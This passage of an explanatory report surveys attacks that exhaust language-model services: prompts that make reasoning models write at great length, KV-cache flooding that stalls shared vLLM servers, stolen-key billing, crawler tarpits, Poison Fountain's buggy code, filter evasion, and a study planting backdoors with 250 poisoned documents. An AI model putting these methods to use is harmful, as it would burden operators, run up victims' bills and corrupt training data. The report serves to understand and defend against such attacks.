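| ThinkTrap (Li and colleagues) | Permission to send prompts | A 20-token prompt that fills the 4,096 tokens allowed | A prompt that is hard to read and a very long output |
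| Broken problems (Wang and colleagues) | Permission to send prompts, and about 60 test queries | A longest response 26.1 times the normal one | A problem that makes no sense and a long, hesitant response |
| Signs (Han and colleagues) | A sign in view of the camera | 6.96 times the delay | A readable sign with odd wording |

ThinkTrap is cheap to prepare. Li and colleagues tested eight models and needed only 10,000 tokens of output to find a successful prompt for four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and up to 100,000 for the others. They estimate the cost at about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents for the OpenAI model they tested. Prompts found for one model usually had little effect on unrelated models, which mostly wrote fewer than 800 tokens in response, so an attacker would have to repeat the search for each new target.

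If a service charges by the token, attackers pay for the output their prompts produce, so the attack is a poor way to run up the provider's bill. It is more dangerous to services that are free or charge a flat fee, and to those with no spare computing capacity.

Wang and colleagues made models reason at greater length by giving them problems with no sensible solution. Their program removed facts from mathematics problems, added facts from other problems and swapped the questions, then kept the versions that led to the longest and most hesitant reasoning. The figure of 26.1 times compares DeepSeek-R1's longest response to a set of competition problems before the attack (467 tokens) with its longest afterwards (12,206). Its average response grew by nearly the same factor, from 355 tokens to 8,817. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less affected on simple word problems, where its average rose from 455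 to 594.

A request can become expensive without malicious intent. In tests on simple word problems, DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 202 tokens to 2,319 when the problems lacked a necessary fact. A student who forgets to copy a line of a homework problem could have the same effect. A very long response to a defective question is therefore weak evidence of an attack, especially if it happens only once.

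In the robot study, Han and colleagues measured delay instead of cost. They added readable text to 3,000 photographs of roads and asked three models what a vehicle should do. Delay increased up to 6.96 times for Gemma3, the model on which they had developed the text, and up to 3.11 times for the other two. They also placed a printed sign in front of a small robotic vehicle in an office and recorded delays of 2.03 to 4.74 times the normal length.

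A delay can matter more for a robot than for a chatbot, because the right decision is useless if it comes too late. The models in this study were slow even without an attack. In one example, the model took 8.2 seconds to respond to a photograph with a harmless random sign and 47.7 seconds with the attack text. A vehicle that waited eight seconds for each decision would already be unsafe in traffic, so the results are more relevant to robots that can safely pause than to cars on the road.

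Han and colleagues also put text from the two earlier attacks into their photographs. The OverThink prompts slowed Gemma3 by 2.4 to 3.8 times but barely affected the other two models. The ThinkTrap prompts had almost no effect on any of the three. Both attacks were designed for text and weren't adapted for pictures, so they may still work on chatbots. But the results suggest that an attacker can't expect a published prompt to slow down every kind of system.

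All these figures come from experiments. Kumar and colleagues put their decoys into test questions and into repositories they had made themselves. Li and colleagues sent only a limited number of queries to commercial services and measured the damage on servers they had permission to overload. People do publish text that could have a similar effect. For example, Khodayari and colleagues found an instruction to repeat a fixed text indefinitely on many sites, but they couldn't tell from their scan whether it had ever increased an operator's costs. To find out, an operator would have to compare the tokens used by requests that retrieved such a page with those used by similar requests that didn't.

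## Floods of requests and the shared servers they exhaust

One server usually answers many people at once, so a request that keeps it busy for one user could also slow down everyone else. The size of the slowdown depends on how the server divides its time and memory among requests.

### How one server handles many users

A server first processes the whole prompt, which takes a fraction of a second for an ordinary question, and then generates the answer token by token. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, including any time in a queue. The time per output token is the average gap between tokens after the first, which determines how smoothly the text appears.

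To generate a token, the model uses intermediate results from all the earlier ones. The server stores these results, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again at every step. This store is the KV cache, and its size for one request is

bytes = 2 × tokens × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

For each token, the model stores a key and a value in every head of every layer. Layers are the successive stages of the model's calculation, and heads are parallel parts of each layer. A model with 32 layers, 8 heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and 2 bytes per number needs 131,072 bytes per token. If a graphics card has 24 GB free after the model is loaded, it can hold about 183,000 tokens, enough for 366 requests of 500 tokens each but only 22 requests of 8,000.

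A graphics card works most efficiently when it generates tokens for several requests in a batch. In the older method, static batching, the server finishes a whole batch before it starts another. Suppose a batch contains three answers of 100 tokens and one of 4,000, and each token takes 35 milliseconds. The three short answers are complete after 3.5 seconds, but no queued request can start until the long one finishes, after 140 seconds.

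With continuous batching, the server admits a new request whenever one finishes. In the same example, three people from the queue can start after 3.5 seconds while the long answer continues. Popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang work this way. A very long prompt could still hold everyone up while the server reads it, so many servers read long prompts in pieces and generate tokens for other users in between.

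### Whether long answers slow down other people

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can delay other users just by making a model write at length. (This is not the Wang group that turned mathematics problems into nonsense.) They ran the open model Qwen3-8B under vLLM on one Nvidia L40S, a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, with a batch size of 16. The hostile requests used LoopLLM, an existing attack that drives a model into repetitive output.

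Even when 50 to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7%. Their time per output token rose by about 7%, or 5 milliseconds. Output slowed because the card has to read the KV cache of every running request each time it generates a token, and long answers have large caches.

The researchers also derived a limit on the delay. If the server has memory to spare and isn't close to full use, one hostile request adds on average no more than

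time to read the hostile prompt ÷ batch size

to another user's time to first token. With a reading time of 100 milliseconds and a batch size of 16, that is 6.25 milliseconds. The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the formula, so 10,000 tokens delay a newcomer no more than 100 do. The conditions matter, though. An attacker who filled all 16 places with endless answers would leave none for anyone else, and the formula would no longer apply.

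Continuous batching protects other users from delays, but it doesn't lower the operator's bill, because the server still generates every token of the answers to hostile requests.

### When the memory is full

The protection fails when the KV cache uses up the available memory. vLLM divides that memory into blocks and by default admits requests strictly in order of arrival. If 20 blocks are free and the first request in the queue needs 30, every request behind it, even one that needs only 5, waits until a running request frees enough blocks.

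The caches of running requests also keep growing. When no block is left for the next token, vLLM interrupts the request it admitted most recently and frees its memory. Older versions copied the interrupted request's cache to the computer's main memory and fetched it later. The version in the study discards the cache, so it must reprocess the prompt and everything generated so far before it can resume the answer.

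In theory, that repeated work can grow with the square of the text's length, so an interrupted request that is twice as long may take four times as much work to restore. Wang and colleagues call this an upper bound because modern software can reduce it. But when memory is nearly full, a request that needs just one more block can trigger an interruption that makes the server reprocess thousands of tokens. If this keeps happening, the card spends much of its time redoing work and the queue grows.

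Wang and colleagues designed an attack to keep a server in this state and compared it with LoopLLM and ExtendAttack, which makes a model do pointless decoding work. These are other users' average times to first token on a single card, in seconds:

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | New attack, plain-language prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
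| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

The new attack made users of Qwen3-8B wait 75 times as long as normal and users of Gemma3-12B 742 times as long. The paper's abstract gives these figures as the range, but the result for the DeepSeek model, 68 times, is slightly below it. The attack also raised Qwen3-8B's time per output token from 35 to 194 milliseconds, slowing its output from about 29 tokens a second to about five.

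These results also weaken the paper's claim that the older attacks are largely ineffective. LoopLLM raised the time to first token on Qwen3-8B by a few per cent in the earlier test, but twelvefold in this one. The difference is probably due to memory, because the server had to interrupt requests 1,104 times in this test. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack did more damage than the new attack. Long answers can therefore do other users a lot of harm if there are enough of them to fill the memory.

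The average also doesn't show how unevenly the delay was spread across requests. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of ordinary requests waited about 400 seconds or more, and they account for over a third of the average. On Gemma3-12B, the slowest 1% waited 168 seconds or more, but the average was 98 seconds, so long waits must have been much more common there.

The hostile requests cost only $0.75 on Qwen3-8B and $0.67 on Gemma3-12B, at prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. When the researchers replayed real traffic patterns from a public dataset, the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times, because ordinary users had already filled part of the memory. The delay on Qwen3-8B was 41 times the normal one, instead of 75, when ordinary users had longer dialogues.

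SGLang was easier to block in some of the tests. It reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so it can turn new requests away while part of its memory is still empty. On Gemma3-12B, all four attacks tested against it, old and new, produced average waits of 175 to 267 seconds.

### From one graphics card to a commercial service

All of these delays occurred in small models running on a single card. Wang and colleagues also spread a model over more cards while keeping the attack at the same strength. The delay was considerably shorter with four cards than with two, and eight cards neutralised the attack, because more cards have more memory to fill. A stronger attack might have succeeded against eight cards, but it would also have required more resources.

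The attack hardly affected one model, Llama-3.1-8B, even on a single card. The average time to first token was 144 milliseconds without the attack and 127 milliseconds with it, a difference presumably due to chance. The researchers attribute the attack's small effect to the model's context limit of 8,192 tokens and its tendency to finish answers early, which together kept the caches small.

The experiments also used vLLM's default settings. The server didn't limit how much memory one customer could use, didn't let small requests overtake large ones, and didn't filter inputs. The researchers acknowledge that quotas and fairer scheduling would weaken the attack. A large commercial provider has good reason to use such measures, but most providers don't publish how their schedulers work.

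Working with an industry partner, Wang and colleagues observed one commercial deployment, but for safety they didn't attack it. It ran two copies of a much larger model, based on Qwen3-235B, each on eight Nvidia H20 cards. In the busiest period they recorded, the KV cache was between 3% and 63% full. An attacker would have had to fill at least another third of the cache before requests had to queue for space. Other deployments may run closer to their limits.

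Having many copies of the model also protects a large service. An attacker who fills the memory of one copy delays only the people whose requests go to it. Slowing down a service with 1,000 similar copies would take very roughly 1,000 times as much hostile traffic, which an operator is far more likely to notice. The study is therefore most relevant to companies and universities that run an open model on a few cards with default settings. It doesn't show whether the same attack would work on ChatGPT or Gemini.

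### The attack on ChatGPT in November 2023

The best-known flood against a chatbot service was a real-world attack on ChatGPT. On 8 November 2023, the service went down shortly before 9:00 a.m. US Eastern Time and stayed down for about 90 minutes, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first attributed the outages to high user interest after the company announced new features that week.

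OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins at 12:03 p.m. Pacific Time and records a fix 38 minutes later, but the service was failing again by 5:23 p.m. At 7:49 p.m., OpenAI attributed the outages to abnormal traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack". A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a computer with traffic from many machines at once. OpenAI declared the incident resolved the next afternoon, about 25 hours after the first entry, and did not name an attacker in the log.

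A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram, but this is weak evidence because anyone can take credit for an outage that is already in the news. In *United States of America v. Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer* (2024), an indictment of two Sudanese brothers, U.S. prosecutors allege that one of the brothers or a co-conspirator used the group's own server to attack OpenAI's servers on 7 and 8 November, significantly disrupting ChatGPT. They also allege an attack on 6 January 2024 on the web address developers use to access Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

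These allegations were unproven when prosecutors filed them. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the US government seized the group's servers after the brothers' arrest in March 2024, so the allegations may be based on good records.

It isn't clear that this attack was adversarial prompting, because neither OpenAI's log nor the indictment shows whether the models had to process the traffic. The indictment defines a DDoS attack as a flood of "data and/or queries", which covers both junk and real questions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed* reports that a user of OpenAI's API received the error "429 – Too Many Requests" and describes this as consistent with a DDoS attack. But services also return that error when a customer exceeds a limit or when real demand is too high, so it doesn't help much in determining whether the models processed the traffic.

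### Free use of Sourcegraph's model

Some floods come from people who want the answers. Sourcegraph's *Security update* describes one that the company experienced in August 2023. Sourcegraph, which makes tools for programmers, offered a free version of Cody, its AI coding assistant, and limited how much each account could use it.

On 14 July a Sourcegraph engineer accidentally published an administrator's access token, a secret string that works like a password. The company's automated checks missed it. Someone opened an ordinary account on 28 August and used the token two days later to become an administrator.

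That person, or someone connected to them, created an app that let people send requests to the language model behind Sourcegraph's service. Users only had to open a free account and ask the intruder to raise their limit. The app and its instructions spread quickly and received close to 2 million views, though presumably far fewer people used the app. Sourcegraph noticed the jump in traffic and removed the intruder about six and a half hours after they became an administrator.

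OWASP lists the Sourcegraph case as a "DoS Attack" in its references on unbounded consumption, but Sourcegraph's own account describes people getting a paid service for free and mentions no outage. Ordinary users were still affected, because the company temporarily lowered the limits for everyone on the free version while it investigated.

The prompts may all have been ordinary. A programmer who used the app to fix code sent the same kind of request as a legitimate customer, so a filter that examined prompts would not have detected the misuse. The signs were in the account records, where a small number of users suddenly had much higher limits.

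### Bills run up on stolen keys

A thief can also use a model at another customer's expense. Developers who build on a commercial model receive an API key, a string that their software sends with every request so that the provider knows whom to charge. If someone else copies the key and sends requests with it, the provider charges the key's owner.

Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* describes the largest of several bills that victims reported in 2026. A company of three developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. On 11 and 12 February, someone used its API key to make $82,314 worth of requests, about 457 times the usual monthly bill, mostly to Google's Gemini 3 Pro models for images and text. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the company tried to negotiate with Google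 but, by its own account, received no offer to adjust the bill. Both articles rely on what one of the developers wrote on Reddit.

Losses can build up fast. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a developer's post on Google's developer forum, describes charges of about $6,000 within about 40 minutes on 28 April. The project had been idle since the previous November. As the title indicates, the API key was in the code that the website sent to visitors' browsers, where anyone could read it. Google's automated systems suspended the project soon after the spike.

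Other victims hadn't knowingly given their key access to a language model. A key for Google Maps often sits in a web page's public code, because the page needs it to display a map. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a member of a Brazilian family with a small tyre shop reports a $14,000 bill on a Maps key that had also started working for Gemini without warning. According to the post, the charges came nine days before Google's 19 June deadline for customers to restrict such keys. Another post, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, describes a dispute over a Maps key from 2018, which Google had not resolved after two months.

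These forum posts are the victims' own accounts, written to persuade Google to cancel the charges, and nobody has independently verified the amounts. In each account, strangers could obtain a key with access to an expensive model, and the bill was far above the account's normal use. The posts aren't good evidence of how common such thefts are, since people with a shocking bill are much more likely to post than those who lost $50.

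The family in Brazil also reports that billing data took 10 hours to appear. At the rate in the April case, about $150 a minute, a thief could run up $90,000 in charges in that time. An owner who relies on the billing page may therefore notice the problem only after most of the money is gone.

### Four motives behind similar traffic

In each of these cases, the operator or the key's owner first saw a sudden rise in use. The sender may want to cause an outage, cost the victim money, get free computation, or protest. An outage and a denial of wallet can both begin with a large number of requests.

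The sender's aim affects what the traffic is likely to look like:

| Motive | What the sender wants | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Other users unable to get answers | Many requests at once, with no use made of the answers |
| Financial harm | A large bill for the victim | Expensive requests at a steady rate, with no use made of the answers |
| Theft of computation | Answers to use or sell | Varied and sensible requests |
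| Protest | Public attention | A public statement, and a target chosen for what it represents |

A careful attacker could disguise most of these clues, and the operator often can't see whether anyone uses the answers. Much of the $82,314 bill, for example, was for generating images, which people can sell or use, so theft is the most likely explanation. But someone who only wanted to ruin the company could have sent the same requests.

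The attacker's motive affects how an attack proceeds and what stops it. A thief using a stolen key wants the service to keep running and the owner to notice nothing, while someone trying to cause an outage needs people to notice. Revoking the key ends the theft but doesn't stop a flood sent through thousands of free accounts. Protesters may continue even if the attack earns them no money.

Anonymous Sudan seems to have had several motives. It gave political reasons for attacking OpenAI, including a "general biasness towards Israel and against Palestine", according to HotHardware's *OpenAI Scrambles To Fix ChatGPT Outage After It Gets Slammed*. SoS-VO's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* adds that the group objected to OpenAI as an American organisation. The messages about OpenAI quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice contain no demand for money. In one, the group threatened to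 force OpenAI to admit that it was under attack.

The group did ask other victims for money. The indictment quotes a demand for $1 million from Microsoft in June 2023, and an offer the following month to negotiate a price for leaving alone Archive of Our Own, a non-profit fan fiction site. Prosecutors also allege that the group rented out its attack tools, and Krebs on Security mentions a $500-an-hour package for shutting down internet providers. CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang* puts the alleged total at 35,000 attacks in a year. Taking down ChatGPT was also good advertising for the group's rental business, whatever the group thought of OpenAI's politics.

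A sudden rise in use may come entirely from legitimate users. Altman's first explanation for the outages was wrong or at least incomplete, but it was reasonable, because OpenAI had just given millions of people a reason to try its new features. An operator who assumes that a surge is an attack may block real customers when demand is highest.

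## Websites that feed junk to AI crawlers

Many website owners get a flood of requests from AI companies' crawlers, programs that download pages and follow their links to more pages. Some of the pages become training data, and others supply material for assistants that search the web. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that in a day, OpenAI's training crawler hit one man's "content farm" more than 3 million times, and that in a day, Anthropic's hit the repair company iFixit more than a million times. In *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026), a site owner complains that bots from Meta and Anthropic keep requesting the same static pages.

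Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which parts of a site to avoid, but nothing forces a crawler to obey it. According to 404 Media, some companies ignore the file or get around it, and the names of their bots often change, so an owner may not know which ones to exclude.

Some website owners have responded with hidden instructions to keep AI systems away, like those found in scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues. Others send crawlers junk to waste their time, to find out which visitors are crawlers, or to corrupt the models that train on the pages. These owners see themselves as the defenders. Their junk counts as adversarial prompting only if a deployed assistant fetches it to answer a question.

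### An endless supply of pages

A tarpit is a set of generated pages that link endlessly to one another to trap automated crawlers. In January 2025, a pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B, released one called Nepenthes, after a carnivorous plant. A site owner sets it up at an address on their site and can use robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away from it. If a crawler ignores robots.txt and follows a link into the tarpit, Nepenthes generates a page with many random links that lead to more such pages. The crawler adds these links to its list and continues. The pages never run out because Nepenthes creates each one only when a crawler requests it.

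The text can come from a Markov chain, a simple generator that chooses each word according to what followed the previous words in a sample text. In *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), the owner of one installation describes using Homer's *Iliad* as the sample. The result has the vocabulary of real prose but no meaning.

Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (2025) explains that Nepenthes deliberately delivers its pages slowly, which uses little of the host's processor time. If each page took 20 seconds to arrive, a crawler requesting one at a time would collect 4,320 pages of nonsense in a day. But this would tie up only one connection, which a company running thousands at once would barely notice. Aaron B acknowledged to 404 Media that the crawlers download from large parts of the internet at the same time, but argued that those in the trap still waste resources.

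Iocaine, another program from 2025, runs behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request to a site and decides where to send it. The documentation for version 1.0.0 describes sending garbage to AI crawlers and normal pages to everyone else, without trying to slow the crawlers down. By version 2.4.0, owners could write their own rules for each request, and Iocaine's stated purpose was to waste the crawlers' resources while keeping the owner's costs low. Even if the crawler's operator doesn't mind the waste, the owner can benefit, because a page of random words may take less work to produce than a real page that needs a database.

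### Recognising a crawler

Junk pages can also help a site owner recognise crawlers. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Iocaine's developer explained that every link in the maze can contain a string that appears nowhere else. If a visitor later requests an address with that string, the address must have come from the maze, so the software can send the visitor back there. This works even if the visitor has changed its name, or is a different crawler using a list of links the first one collected.

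Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and handles their traffic, uses the idea on a much larger scale. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (19 March 2025) announced a free option that adds hidden links to a customer's pages when Cloudflare detects suspicious crawling. The links lead to AI-generated pages that Cloudflare has stored in advance. People can't see the links, and Cloudflare reasons that no human would go four pages deep into irrelevant text, so it treats any visitor that does as a bot. It adds what it learns to the bot-detection system it runs for all its customers.

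Cloudflare prefers feeding crawlers junk to blocking them because blocking alerts the operator, who can then try another disguise. The argument is sensible, but the company was announcing a new product and gave no figures for how many crawlers it had caught or how often it had mistaken a person for a crawler.

### A billion requests to an invented company

On Hacker News, someone claiming to run an AI company said that tarpits were easy to avoid. Aaron B replied that several million lines of server logs showed otherwise, even for Google's crawler. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) provides better evidence of how crawlers handle an endless site. It describes a website for a fictitious company, with billions of possible pages, that did not slow or block bots. The site received 1 billion requests in five months, for about 969 million different addresses.

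| Crawler | Page requests (millions) | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 247.6 | 91 |
| OpenAI (GPTBot) | 150.7 | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 | 836 |
| Anthropic (ClaudeBot) | 63.1 | 244,916 |
| Semrush (SemrushBot) | 45.7 | 1,043,673 |
| Amazon (Amazonbot) | 41.6 | 137 |
| Meta (ExternalAgent) | 32.6 | 1 |

Silvers says the five busiest bots' share is more than 75%, but his totals for them add up to about 60%. Either way, crawlers from several large companies downloaded tens of millions of worthless pages without leaving, so tarpits can still trap them.

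The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could share one copy of robots.txt among all its bots. OpenAI's search crawler requested the file 194,888 times, and another Meta bot requested it 104,157 times. Silvers also wanted the bots to come, so his experiment didn't test whether they obey the file.

He did find one clear case of disguise, in which the traffic he attributes to Alibaba was labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser arriving from Google. A rule that excluded Alibaba's crawler by name would not have affected it. The attribution is less certain, since Alibaba's cloud customers could also send requests from its network.

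A crawler can escape a tarpit by limiting the number of pages it takes from one site. Silvers suspects that many bots apply such limits to each subdomain separately, because more than a dozen of his subdomains each received roughly 10 million requests.

The junk pages still wasted little of the crawler operators' resources. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that AI crawlers sent its network more than 50 billion requests a day, so a billion requests is about half an hour of that traffic.

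### From a junk page to a training set

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI crawlers to a practically endless stream of code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity on its website and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The claim that its members work for major US AI companies comes from a single source who spoke to The Register.

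A poisoned page can harm a model only if a crawler collects it and it passes the developer's filters. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine through both steps. They found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, all from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. The true number is probably higher, but still likely to be a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages. One Nepenthes page had also reached FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models.

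*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) notes that developers routinely filter out templated listings and other obvious junk. Zhang and colleagues ran the tools' output through public versions of such filters. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed, but 91.9% passed once the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The filters evidently judge a text largely by its form, which the owner of a tarpit could change with almost no effort.

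A public filter for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's unmodified code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the programming site GitHub, even though 66.5% of the Poison Fountain samples had made-up facts, broken logic or other defects. These results weaken the objection that developers can simply clean such code out of their data. But AI companies' private filters may be stricter, and some companies could run the code to see whether it works.

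### How much junk a model can absorb

Junk text that reaches a training set may do little damage to the model. For *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues trained several models of GPT-2's size on web text mixed with random tokens. They measured the models' loss on clean text, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss rose by 0.2% when 5% of the training data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was noise.

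Models trained on noisy data did about as well on practical tests as those trained on clean data. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.3% for a model trained on data with 20% noise, compared with 71.2% for one trained on clean data. Noise drawn from a narrow part of the vocabulary lowered the average by 1.4 percentage points with one type of classifier, but not with another.

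Ru and colleagues explain the small effect by assuming that ordinary text and random noise never overlap. The model can then learn to predict nonsense after nonsense without much change to its predictions after a normal sentence. The assumption holds less well for a tarpit's imitation of Homer, which uses real words in a plausible order, and it fails for Poison Fountain's code, which looks like real code. Plausible errors could therefore do more harm per page than random tokens. Nobody has shown how many such pages it would take to make a large model noticeably worse at programming.

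### The 250-document experiment

People who hope to poison models can cite an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

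Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison. One possible reason the percentage matters so little is that larger models learn from fewer examples. Clean documents also don't contain the trigger, so they give the model little reason to unlearn what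 follows it.

The 564 documents in Common Crawl have not necessarily poisoned any model, even though they are more than twice as many as the researchers' 250. The researchers' documents all repeated the same association with the same trigger phrase, while pages from a tarpit have no common trigger or association. The poisoned models also behaved normally whenever the trigger was absent. Making a model worse at everything requires an effect on ordinary inputs, and the experiment with random noise suggests that noise may not achieve this even when it makes up a fifth of the training data.

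The backdoor also may not survive in a finished product. Developers train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor lasts through that stage. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In its account of the work, Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models, and notes that earlier research found harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safety training, harder to plant than gibberish.

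Anthropic also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but going second does give developers an advantage. They can use it only if they know what to look for, and a few hundred documents are hard to find among billions.

### Objections to the traps

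Traps cost money to run. At its busiest, Silvers's site served about 1,500 requests a second, and the Alibaba traffic once overwhelmed his server. He depended on donated computing and network capacity. Nepenthes avoids most of this cost by serving pages slowly, and Cloudflare does so by storing its pages in advance, but a small site that serves junk at full speed could spend more than it saves.

A trap can also harm the owner's place in search results if a search engine's crawler spends its visits on nonsense. Cloudflare marks its decoy pages so that search engines won't index them, and shows the links only to suspected scrapers, not to crawlers it has verified. The owner in *Nepenthes tarpit* replies that his robots.txt forbids all crawling, so crawlers that follow it won't enter the trap. But search engines that follow it won't crawl his real pages either. An owner can avoid this problem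 by forbidding only the trap's address.

These traps may also catch people, because no system can perfectly distinguish a bot from an unusual browser. A person whom Cloudflare mistakes for a bot still gets the normal page, with a few links they can't see, but Iocaine could send them garbage instead. The documentation for Iocaine version 3.5.1 says it won't place an undue burden on benign visitors, but whether that holds on a given site depends on the owner's rules.

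Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) predicts an arms race that will waste a lot of energy, as crawlers become stealthier and better at filtering junk, and the traps become more convincing. Cloudflare had already argued that blocking crawlers leads to an arms race. Hiding the traps may delay the crawlers' response, but crawler operators can learn about them from Cloudflare's announcement.

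TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage. If Poison Fountain succeeded, programmers who had never scraped anyone's pages would also receive faulty code. University researchers and small developers might suffer first, since they are more likely to rely on public archives and filters. Cloudflare says it fills its decoy pages with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, so a model trained on them would at worst learn some irrelevant science.

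## Limits on volume and cost

Providers and operators limit bulk and costly input at several points, from the opening of an account to the monthly bill. The provider, which runs the model, sets some of these limits to share its hardware and prevent fraud. The operator has to set others, because the provider treats the operator as a single customer. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the limits apply to organisations and projects, not to individual users. A shop with 10,000 chatbot customers therefore has one allowance for all of them, and one customer could use it up unless the shop limits each person's use.

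OWASP lists 15 controls against unbounded consumption. Seven directly restrict volume or cost: limits on input size, rate limits, management of each user's share of resources, timeouts, monitoring, limits on queued actions, and "graceful degradation" (keeping part of a service running under heavy load). Most of the others protect the model from being copied or the systems around it from intruders. The list contains no figures, so operators have to decide how large an input or how long a wait is reasonable.

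### Checks before the model runs

Providers usually set lower limits for new customers than for established ones. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that new organisations may start below the standard limits, partly to prevent fraud, and that their limits rise automatically as they use the service. OpenAI raises customers' limits based on how much they have paid. A customer who has paid $5 can use up to $100 of computation a month, and one who has paid $1,000 can use up to $200,000.

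These rules stop a stranger from opening an account and flooding the service with requests at the maximum rate an hour later. They also limit an honest company whose new product becomes popular in its first week.

The operator of a free chatbot can add a bot check, such as Cloudflare's, or require people to log in. Bot checks are of little use to a provider selling access to developers, because legitimate requests also come from programs.

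The operator's software can next count the tokens in a message and reject it if there are too many, before the model processes it. This blocks attackers who paste in very long texts, but it also blocks legitimate users such as a lawyer with 400 pages of contracts. It doesn't stop ThinkTrap, whose prompts can be as short as 20 tokens.

### The token bucket

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens one account may use in a given time. The simplest method is to count requests and reset the count every minute. With a limit of 60, a customer could still send 120 requests almost at once, 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next.

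Anthropic instead uses an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits, not pieces of text, so "credits" is a clearer name for them. Each account has a bucket that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. When a request arrives, the server works out

credits available = the smaller of (capacity) and (credits left + refill rate × seconds since the last update).

If the bucket holds enough credits for the request, the server accepts it and subtracts the credits it requires. Otherwise, the server rejects the request and leaves the credits in the bucket.

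Suppose the bucket holds 10 credits, gains one per second, and each request costs one. A customer who has been idle can send 10 requests at once, but an eleventh sent at the same moment fails. Three seconds later the customer can send three more. Over any period, the most that anyone can send is

capacity + refill rate × length of the period,

which is 70 requests in a minute here. The capacity determines how large a burst the server tolerates, and the refill rate determines the long-run average. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, so a customer can get an error after a short burst without having sent 60 requests.

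Both companies also restrict how fast a customer's use can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase that by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer would reach about 5 million after an hour. A customer whose use grows faster can get an error even within the ordinary limits. This makes a sudden flood of requests harder, but it would also affect legitimate surges, such as traffic to a news site on election night.

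Customers whose requests are rejected can add to the load by trying again. If an application makes up to four attempts, and its software library makes up to three for each of those, one question can produce 12 requests. OpenAI advises developers to wait longer after each failure and to add a small random delay, so that programs don't all retry at the same moment. It also counts failed requests towards the limit per minute, so a program that keeps resending can use up its own limit.

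### Why counting requests is not enough

The bucket works equally well with requests or text tokens as the unit, but the choice of unit matters a great deal. Take a service that allows 60 requests a minute, and the question about Mars from the OverThink study, which used 384 reasoning tokens normally and 10,624 with a decoy task:

normal: 60 × 384 = 23,040 tokens a minute

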